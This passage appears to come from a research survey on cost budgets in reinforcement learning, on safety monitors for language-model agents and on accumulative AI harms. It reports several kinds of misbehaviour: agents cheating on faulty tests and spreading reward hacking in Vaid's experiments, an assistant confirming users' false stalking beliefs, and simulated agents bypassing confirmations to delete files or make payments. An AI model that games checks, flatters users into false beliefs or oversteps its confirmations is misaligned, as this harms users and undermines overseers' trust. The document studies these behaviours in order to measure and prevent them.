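Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned the running total into a general method for almost-sure limits. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The method has four parts:

1. At the start of a run, the remaining budget z(0) equals b.
2. After each step, z(t+1) = (z(t) − c(t)) / γ, where γ is the discount factor for cost.
3. The agent observes z along with the rest of the state when it chooses an action.
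4. While z is at least 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead.

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the terms of the current step. Suppose 10 units remain, the agent incurs a cost of 1, and γ is 0.9. The remaining 9 units will cover 10 units of cost at the next step, because each of those units is discounted to 0.9. With γ = 1, which the team used in its experiments, z falls by the cost of each step.

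Because costs are never negative, an agent that has overspent its budget cannot get back under it. If the penalty for overspending were infinite, any policy with a chance of overspending would have an infinitely bad average result, so the best policy would stay within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. Real training needs a finite penalty. In one task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced overspending, but some overspending returned at values of 10,000 and above, probably because such large values cause numerical errors.

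The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so a designer can add it to almost any algorithm. Sootla and colleagues added it to three standard ones and trained them to swing a pendulum upright while limiting the time it spent at unsafe angles. Every test run with the method stayed within the budget, while some runs of the Lagrangian versions exceeded it. On a double pendulum, the algorithms with average limits learned to favour safety from some starting positions and the task from others. When the team hid the remaining budget from the Sauté agent on this task, the agent became so cautious that it left much of the budget unused and performed worse. In a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs still exceeded the budget.

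A Sauté agent can also exceed its cost budget while learning. In their second paper, Sootla and colleagues reduced these overruns by starting with a strict budget and gradually loosening it.

Observing the budget helps only if the agent has a safe way to do its job. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of the Sauté approach and three other kinds of stricter training on one of their navigation tasks. As they tightened the limits, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130, against a budget of 25. Several methods succeeded on tasks where a simulated robot had to run within a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that safe runs with a high return were common in the running tasks but rare or absent in the navigation tasks.

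*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining cost budget to steer a language model while it writes. Another model scores the unfinished reply for safety, and each cost reduces the budget. In theory, this makes replies safe with a probability close to 1. In tests, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's replies and 100% of Beaver-7B-v3's were safe. The budget resets with each reply, so it can't limit a harm that builds up over many replies.

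### Charging only for the excess

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) combines a running total with a multiplier. It requires the average amount by which runs exceed the budget, E[max(C − b, 0)], to be close to zero. Costs below the budget are not penalized. For the policy with ten bad runs in 100, the average excess is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5, so the multiplier rises even though the average cost is within the budget.

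They also train one agent on random budgets between 0 and 30, so a designer can choose the budget after training. The table shows results for a navigation task with a budget of 25.

| What the limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, random budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
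| Excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess cut the share of runs over budget by about three-quarters and reduced the return by only 2%. In the second row, the worst tenth of runs must have had an average cost of about 31, only slightly over the budget. Navigation may therefore be less difficult than Tetteh and Fleming's failures suggest, though they didn't test this task.

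Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that the running total works much better without discounting. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the algorithm divides by it at every step, a cost of 1 at the start grows to about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, and the agent has to learn what to do across an enormous range of values. An undiscounted total also matches the limit the designer cares about.

### Budgets without episodes

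In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study agents that run continuously, without restarting, and must keep their long-run average cost within a limit. They note that limiting discounted cost doesn't guarantee this.

Their agent observes z, the total by which it has exceeded the limit so far, minus any savings. Its score for a step is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

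where z′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is zero when the agent is within its limit overall and rises as the violation grows. As in the history-difference score, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus a penalty for the final violation. Φ grows in a straight line once z is large, which keeps the penalty for any one step bounded.

Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the total violation after T steps and the total reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit both grow at most roughly in proportion to √T. If the agent runs four times as long, the bound on total violation roughly doubles, and the bound on average violation per step roughly halves. In simulations of 32,000 steps, both totals grew ever more slowly, while two of the competing methods kept breaking the limit at a steady rate. The proof assumes that the agent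 knows the reward and cost functions from the start and must learn only how its actions change the state.

However, a limit on the long-run average does little to keep a stock below a dangerous level. If farms release 25 units a day for 100 days and nothing for the next 25, they average 20 a day, which is the most the lake can absorb, but the lake still turns toxic on day 80.

### Twenty-five farms and one budget

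Suppose each toxic day adds 1 to the cost and the budget is zero. Thirty-day episodes that start with a clean lake never include a toxic day, so the penalty stays at 0 unless episodes run past day 80 or start with a polluted lake.

The agents also need to observe the stock, x. The lake's remaining capacity is z = 1,000 − x, and it changes each day as follows:

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.02x(t) − total daily runoff

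This is a remaining budget like the one in Sauté RL, except that the lake restores 2% of its stock each day. Without the safety margin used in the Clean Water Act example, the joint cap is 20 units a day, or 0.8 for each of the 25 farms.

That cap is stricter than necessary at first. Agents that observe the stock could release the full 25 units a day until day 79 and then cut back to 20, which would keep the lake at about 997 units. They would release 395 more units than farms that followed the cap from the start. This plan leaves almost no room for error, so a designer would want a lower ceiling.

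With a joint cap, the algorithm compares the farms' total runoff with the cap of 20 and gives every agent the same penalty, λ, per unit of cost. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Bears the Burden?* that this enforces the cap without deciding who should cut back. Their method assigns agent i a share ρ(i) of the responsibility and a penalty of Nλρ(i) per unit of cost, where N is the number of agents and the shares add up to 1. If the shares are equal, every agent's penalty is λ again. The algorithm adjusts the shares to raise the agents' combined reward.

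In one test, three buildings shared a limit on electricity use. The method gave larger shares to the two buildings that were cooling too much. Comfort improved, and average use stayed just within the limit. In another test, 400 agents managed stocks of goods. The method raised their combined reward, but one of the two shared costs remained over budget. If the farms don't affect one another's profits, a common price should in theory be enough, because each farm will cut back until preventing another unit would cost more than the price. Learned shares are more useful when agents affect one another or haven't finished learning.

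The agents also have to agree, while running, on the penalty for using the shared budget. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), simulated electricity users shared a cap on demand. Each agent observed its own estimate of the penalty and could compare it with its neighbours' estimates. Without that communication, the agents stayed under the cap only by putting off their demand indefinitely. When they could communicate, they met both the cap and the demand, and the method worked with as many as 1,000 agents. But it assumes that one agent's actions never change another agent's state, which is false for farms that all observe the same lake. It also limits only the long-run average, so it would allow the 100-day burst.

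### What a budget takes for granted

All these methods need a cost for each step. Units of runoff are easy to count, but for many harms a designer would first have to learn the cost from people's judgements.

The budget also has to be right. If the lake actually turns toxic at 900 units, farms that keep to 20 units a day will poison it on day 114 without ever breaking their limit. And if a sensor reads 5% too low, agents that rely on it could let the stock reach about 1,050 units while the reading stays at 1,000.

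Finally, someone has to account for every contributor. If a 26th farm outside the scheme releases 1 unit a day, the daily total is 21 and the lake turns toxic on day 151, even though all 25 agents keep to 0.8. Agents that observe the stock could cut their releases to 0.76 each, but they are unlikely to learn this unless their training includes polluters they don't control.

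## Learning step scores from verdicts on whole trajectories

A cost budget needs a cost for every step, and for some harms nobody can specify one. A driver may have to leave the lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. A sensor can time how long the car spends outside the lane, but two seconds outside it may be sensible at low speed and reckless at high speed in the rain. Someone who watches the whole drive can still judge whether it was acceptable.

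*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns step costs from such verdicts without being given the true costs or the size of the budget. Its only data are runs, or the opening parts of runs, that a person or program has marked as acceptable so far or not.

### From one verdict to many costs

A neural network, the estimator, reads a run one step at a time and carries forward a short summary of what has happened. After step t it gives p(t), the estimated probability that the run has not yet become unacceptable. The credit for a step is the ratio of successive estimates:

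credit(t) = p(t) / p(t−1), with p(0) = 1

Multiplying the credits gives the estimate for the whole run, because every intermediate estimate cancels. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so if each step's penalty is −ln credit(t), the penalties add up to −ln p(T). This is the history-difference score with the logarithm of the estimated probability as the utility.

Here is an invented drive of four steps:

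| Step | Estimate | Credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car keeps to its lane | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2. It crosses the line slowly to pass a pothole | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3. It speeds up while still outside the lane | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4. It returns to the lane | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The credits multiply to 0.36 and the costs add up to 1.02, which is −ln 0.36. Nearly all of the cost falls on speeding up outside the lane.

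Training compares the estimates only with the verdicts, so a single verdict at the end of this drive could determine the total cost but not how it is divided among the steps. Four equal costs of about 0.26 would fit just as well. The estimator separates the steps by comparing drives. If slow detours also occur in acceptable drives, a high cost for step 2 would make those drives look unacceptable too.

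The designer chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, say 90%. The average total cost per run must then be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This is an ordinary limit on a sum of step costs, so the Lagrangian method can enforce it, but it is stricter than the designer's target. Suppose the estimator gives 95 of 100 runs a probability of 1 and the other five a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

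The agent observes the estimator's summary as well as the current state, because the cost of its next step depends on what it has already done. As the agent's behaviour changes during training, the method collects verdicts on the new runs whose total cost is most uncertain and retrains the estimator.

### Twelve robot tasks

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in which simulated robots had to keep to a speed limit or stay inside a boundary. Each unsafe step added 1 to a run's total, and the run became unacceptable once the total passed 25. A program applied this rule to produce the verdicts, but the agent and the estimator had no access to the per-step values or the limit of 25.

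TraCeS kept the average cost at or below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler estimator, which also had to learn both the costs and the limit, did so in five. A standard Lagrangian algorithm that was given both did so in only seven, because its cost tends to swing above and below the limit. On three of the four speed-limit tasks, however, TraCeS earned 13% to 21% less reward than the Lagrangian algorithm and had a higher average cost.

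During training it needed verdicts on between about 2,600 and 8,800 runs per task. With only 1,000, it still met the limit in every task but lost some reward. But each run had many verdicts. In the longer tasks the program gave one every 20 steps, or 50 for a run of 1,000 steps. When Low and colleagues provided only a final verdict, on 5,000 runs per task, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, reaching 51 in one. The method therefore works best when someone can judge a run while it is in progress.

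The results also omit the share of acceptable runs, which the method tries to control. They include only the average cost, which can hide a few very bad runs.

In one small test, a human judge marked whether a simulated running robot had fallen within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled runs per trial, TraCeS agents stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 10 for the simpler estimator. A fall is easy to see and happens at one moment, so this test gives little evidence about harms that build up.

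The 12 main tasks did involve accumulation, and their estimated cost tended to peak near the step at which the total crossed 25. That peak fits the verdicts, but the earlier unsafe steps had contributed just as much to the total. In the lake example, a well-trained estimate would stay close to 1 for most of the eighty days and drop around day 80, so the last releases would receive nearly all the estimated cost.

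### When harm can be undone

TraCeS assumes that an unacceptable run can never become acceptable again. The estimator keeps every credit between 0 and 1, so its estimate can never rise. The lay summary of *TraCeS* gives examples that fit this assumption: crashing, entering a forbidden area and exceeding a cumulative safety budget.

The lake can recover if enough farms close, but the method can't reward the agents for closing them because no credit can exceed 1. A designer could make the assumption true by asking whether the lake has *ever* been toxic. The estimate would then be close to zero after the first toxic day, and the agents would face almost no penalty for further pollution. Separate verdicts on the first, tenth and hundredth toxic day would restore some of the incentive to limit the damage.

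The same design prevents the estimator from correcting a false alarm. If an agent deletes a folder, the estimate may reasonably fall. If the next step reveals a complete backup, the estimate should rise again, but it can't.

### Copying the verdict to every step

RLSF, an earlier method, handles verdicts more crudely. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a stretch of a run as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. RLSF copies that label to every step in the stretch. If a step appears g times in safe stretches and b times in unsafe ones, its estimated chance of being safe is

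g / (g + b)

and it gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half. A harmless step that appears 200 times in safe stretches and 300 times in unsafe ones scores 0.4, so RLSF penalizes it.

These errors all overestimate the cost. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe stretch, so with enough accurate feedback the learned cost is never too low, and an agent that stays within the learned budget also stays within the true one. However, the overestimates make the agent too cautious. Shorter stretches reduce this problem, but only labelling every step separately is certain to remove it.

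This guarantee holds only if every harm includes a step that is unsafe by itself. No single release into the lake is, so whether RLSF gives a release a cost of 0 or 1 would depend on which runs the evaluator happened to see. In their experiments, Chirra and colleagues used whole-run labels only for tasks that allowed no violations, and labelled single steps for tasks that allowed some.

RLSF can still do well when its assumptions hold. Low and colleagues ran it on eight of their tasks and gave it the safety cost limit of 25, which it met in seven. On two of the speed-limit tasks, it earned more reward than TraCeS with a far lower safety cost, though it also used more labelled runs.

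For harms that depend on history, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) describes a model closer to TraCeS. It too multiplies step probabilities and gives the agent a learned summary of the run so far, without which the agent could not fully meet the constraint. The model counts a run as unsafe if any stretch of it is unsafe, and a stretch can be as long as the run, so the definition can cover harms that accumulate. But its labels came from a fixed set of runs produced beforehand by an agent without safety limits. TraCeS adds new verdicts as the agent changes, and it works with any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

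### Forecasting trouble in language-model agents

Guards for language-model agents face the same shortage of step labels. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method from TraCeS, despite the similar name. After each step, TRACES estimates the probability that the run will end up unsafe, whereas TraCeS estimates whether the run has already become unacceptable. The TRACES estimate can therefore rise before any harm occurs.

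A second language model reads the record of the run. TRACES takes that model's internal activations at each step, compares them with a small set of learned patterns, and uses a recurrent network to track how the matches change. It trains on one label per run, with three aims:

- The final score should match the label.
- In a safe run, every earlier score should be low. In an unsafe run, earlier scores should be high too, but the first few hardly count and later ones count for more.
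- In an unsafe run, a later score should exceed an earlier one by a set margin.

Li and colleagues tested two versions on ATBench, a set of tool-using runs of which about half are unsafe. The better one classified 85.5% of complete runs correctly, compared with 82.5% for the best version of the guard AgentDoG. The gain was larger on unfinished runs. The two versions scored 78 and 82, and the best competitor scored 63, on a measure of how well the scores separate unsafe runs from safe ones before they end, where 50 is roughly chance and 100 is perfect. But both versions raised an alarm before the end in fewer than half of the unsafe runs.

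In the experiments, a variant that copied the run's label to every step warned early in 87% of unsafe runs, but only 57% of its early alarms were correct. The full method warned early in 41% of them, and 76% of its early alarms were correct.

In one unsafe run, the agent looked up business contacts, entered personal details in a customer database, used account credentials and then opened a payment session without asking for confirmation. The risk score jumped at the sixth step, before the payment. A per-action guard can miss this sort of gradual build-up. But training pushes scores upwards over every unsafe run, regardless of when the danger began, so a rising score alone is not evidence that risk was accumulating.

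### Stopping at the right moment

An early warning is useful only if it doesn't also stop harmless work. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could time warnings correctly without special training. Older benchmarks such as AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench mostly give one verdict per run, so they can't measure timing.

Each of PASTABench's 1,139 runs has a window for intervention that opens at the first sign of danger and closes just before the step that makes harm irreversible. In one example, the window opens when a warning shows that files are tagged "critical asset", and closes before the agent bypasses the confirmation and deletes them. The monitor reads the run turn by turn, decides at each turn whether to stop it, and has to name the type of risk from a list of 13.

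GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, stopped inside the window with the right diagnosis in 40.74% of runs, compared with an average of 28.22%. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. The low rate of late stops is weak evidence of understanding, because a monitor that halted every run at the first turn would never be late.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced those words with neutral ones ("knife" became "culinary implement") and reran the test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 115 premature stops moved into the window, compared with 27 for the open model QwQ-32B. Sun and colleagues conclude that Gemini follows the developing risk better. The result also suggests that the original words triggered many of those 115 early stops.

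Dangers that came from bypassing a safety lock or omitting a required check were the hardest to identify. No model correctly identified more than 32.6% of them before the harm occurred.

These percentages may not carry over to real agents. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote every run, simulating both a careless agent and its environment, and followed a script in which normal work leads to a warning sign and then to harm. Because every run contains a hazard, the test can't show how often a monitor would interrupt entirely harmless runs. GPT-4o did most of the annotation, which may have helped it come first, although human checkers agreed with 90.4% of the annotations. The models are also not the newest, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

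For aggregate harm, the main limitation is that each run is scripted to lead up to one dangerous step. A monitor could get a perfect score on these runs and still miss harm that arises only from many steps together.

### What verdicts can't teach

A verdict can only reflect harm that has appeared by the time someone gives it, so a reviewer who judged the farm agents' thirty-day runs on day 30 would accept them all. If the reviewer waited until day 80 to label the thirty-day records, a forecasting method like TRACES could learn from those labels, but its best possible forecast would be an average over what might happen on the farms after day 30.

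Rare harms produce few useful labels. If one run in 1,000 ends badly, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 labelled runs include no bad ones. Reviewing the runs the estimator is most uncertain about helps only if it has some reason to be uncertain about the right ones. Labels are also uninformative when harm is too common. In Chirra and colleagues' driving tasks, the untrained agent was so dangerous that an evaluator would have marked every long stretch as unsafe, and the method could not have learned from those labels which steps to avoid.

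Finally, the estimator may assign a cost to steps that accompany harm without causing it. Suppose the farm agents check the lake's level more often as it fills up. Frequent checks would then occur mostly in runs that end badly, so an estimator might assign a cost to checking, and agents trained on that cost would check less often. More verdicts within each run can help the estimator identify which steps cause harm, though not in every task. When Low and colleagues gave a verdict every 100 steps instead of every 20, a walking robot's average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and its reward fell by 17%, but a four-legged robot did slightly better.

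A more direct test is to replay a run with one step changed and see whether the verdict changes. This test would assign no blame to the checks on the lake's level, but it would also assign none to any of the releases, because no single release determines when the lake turns toxic. To detect the releases' effect, a designer has to change many of them at once.

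## Evidence that acceptable AI outputs can add up to harm

Researchers also have to compare many outputs, users or months to find an aggregate effect of real AI systems. In the past few years they have done this for creative writing, scientific research, medical skill, private conversations and teams of agents. The quality of the evidence varies widely, and the best-measured effects are not always the most harmful.

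### The same good answer for everyone

In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Scoring each story separately would have shown the improvement and missed the similarity.

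All those ideas came from one model, but different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When the team asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

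Per-step signals may contribute to aggregate harm. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's opinions on each of many answers. Reward models predicted these opinions less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A model trained on reward models' scores could therefore learn to favor one taste even when people's tastes differ.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Time also produced some of the least varied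 answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt made answers more varied.

Neither team collected comparable answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the models' answers are concentrated, and 80.5% of the 750 answers they sampled from 15 models compared time to a river. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that models repeat themselves and one another, but much weaker that this makes human thought more uniform, because the tests didn't measure what users go on to think.

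### What scientists choose to study

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect on scientists by examining 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods, then used embeddings to measure the breadth of topics in a sample of papers.

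Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But together, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and scientists' engagement with one another's work was 22% lower. The range is most likely narrower because AI works best where there is plenty of data, so its users concentrate on the same topics. This choice benefits each of them but may leave other questions neglected.

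The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and the AI group makes up only 0.75% of the total. The range of science as a whole shrinks only if scientists abandon other topics to write these papers, rather than writing them in addition to their other work. Most of the data also concern older machine learning, and Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary.

Later studies have had mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for a share of papers that was 20 percentage points higher among papers using AI than among other papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same areas. The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers in 11 of 12 broad fields, all except mathematics, and different models often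 explored similar ideas.

Studies of whole fields find less evidence of such harm. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. Diversity fell in health and life sciences, where the decline became much steeper at about the time language models arrived, but the timing alone can't show that they caused it. Computer science papers also grew more alike, which the study attributes to researchers moving into the same new areas, such as generative AI.

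*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across a broader range of fields after language models became widespread. That result is descriptive too, and it doesn't rule out a collective narrowing. For example, if every biologist took up the same second subject, each would work on a broader range of subjects, but biology as a whole would become more uniform.

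### Skills that people stop practising

A tool can improve every task it helps with and still leave its users worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomized trials of AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen. One tool raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8% and the other from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both tools would look successful if each assisted examination were scored separately.

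In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before an AI detection tool came into routine use. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool.

Even if the tool caused the whole decline, patients as a group could still benefit. Given that 6-point loss and the gains in the two trials, detection would rise overall once doctors used the tool in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. The loss would affect patients whose doctor had come to rely on the tool but didn't have it that day.

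But the tool may not have caused the drop. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the figure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against blaming AI alone. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

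A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
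|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but the trial was too small to exclude a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also differ in that Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone, but hospitals that adopt such a tool usually intend to keep it.

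People who are still learning may be more vulnerable because they can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The trial covered one short task, so it can't show whether the difference would last or would matter in a job where the assistant is always available.

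In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) explains why nobody can yet extend such findings to whole populations. AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their systems and what the systems produce, but not whether those people are getting better at doing the tasks alone. Controlled studies measure this, but only for small groups, and the results depend heavily on how the AI helps. Fan claims only that existing measurements couldn't detect AI eroding skills across society, not that this is happening.

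### Conversations that users like

The effects of advice can also build up, as when someone asks a chatbot to settle one personal decision after another. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for three risks: that the user might form false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

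Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

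In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three dangers got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often by sending a message it wrote and then regretting it. Ratings can therefore reflect regret that comes quickly but not mistakes that users haven't noticed.

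Scores based on such ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and used a standard reward model to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed the share of harmful replies. The reward model was less misleading than the raw ratings, but it did not reliably discourage the behaviour.

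The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it couldn't follow one person through a year of small decisions, which is a serious limitation for studying slow harm. Many of the severe cases are bad enough for a competent reviewer to flag from the transcript alone, so they do not show that acceptable replies add up to harm. Risky conversations became more common among those users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

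Trials that follow people for longer have found little so far. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomized trials of sustained use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for psychological health.

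Some of the harm may fall on people who never use the chatbot. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) cites experiments in which flattering chatbots left users more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. The other person in the quarrel bears part of that harm but cannot rate the chatbot's responses.

### Agents that share a lake or a mistake

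Groups of AI agents are easier to study than people because researchers can run the same group many times. In one version of GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, five language-model agents fish a shared lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that maximum. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month forever. If they each take 12 tons, a catch that doesn't look reckless by itself, the lake is empty in the third month.

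In a simulation where AI agents fished from a lake, most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best model avoided collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These were 2024 models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the simulation shows that agents can cause this kind of harm without any of them breaking a rule.

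Agents can also lead one another to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. Agents built on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

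A per-step signal can detect this harm, because each cheat breaks an explicit rule. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record later cheated too, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. Rejecting a cheat did not undo the effect of showing it to other agents. To reflect the full harm, the score for the first cheat would have to include the copies it led to.

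Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by that later round.

These experiments are strong because Vaid ran 17 of them with 20,111 agents, registered the plans in advance, and showed that changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit also didn't always last. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent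 took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem. The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

### Three larger claims

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that effects like these could eventually destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On this *accumulative* route to catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken institutions and trust over a long period, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a *decisive* route, in which an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster.

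This argument has the same structure as the lake example. Each disruption adds to the total loss of resilience, and collapse begins when that total reaches a threshold. Kasirzadeh adds that the disruptions may reinforce one another, unlike the farms' releases. The paper leaves locating the threshold to later work, and nobody yet has a measure of society's resilience as clear as a reading of the lake's level.

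Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a second claim, *gradual disempowerment*, in a 2025 paper. Economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy and create. As AI takes over these roles, people will have less influence over the systems they live in, even if no AI ever seizes power. Sharma and colleagues describe a possible halfway stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even if the AI has shifted what their human members say and do away from their own values. A manager who adopts AI to keep up with a rival would be making the kind of small decision that Kahn described at the Ithaca railway.

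Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, define *trajectory neglect* as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions they may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. Li, Jiang and Liu draw on research into social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows only a narrow range of views. They do not say that slow harms are as serious as existential ones, and they accept that repeated use can also help people learn or feel less lonely.

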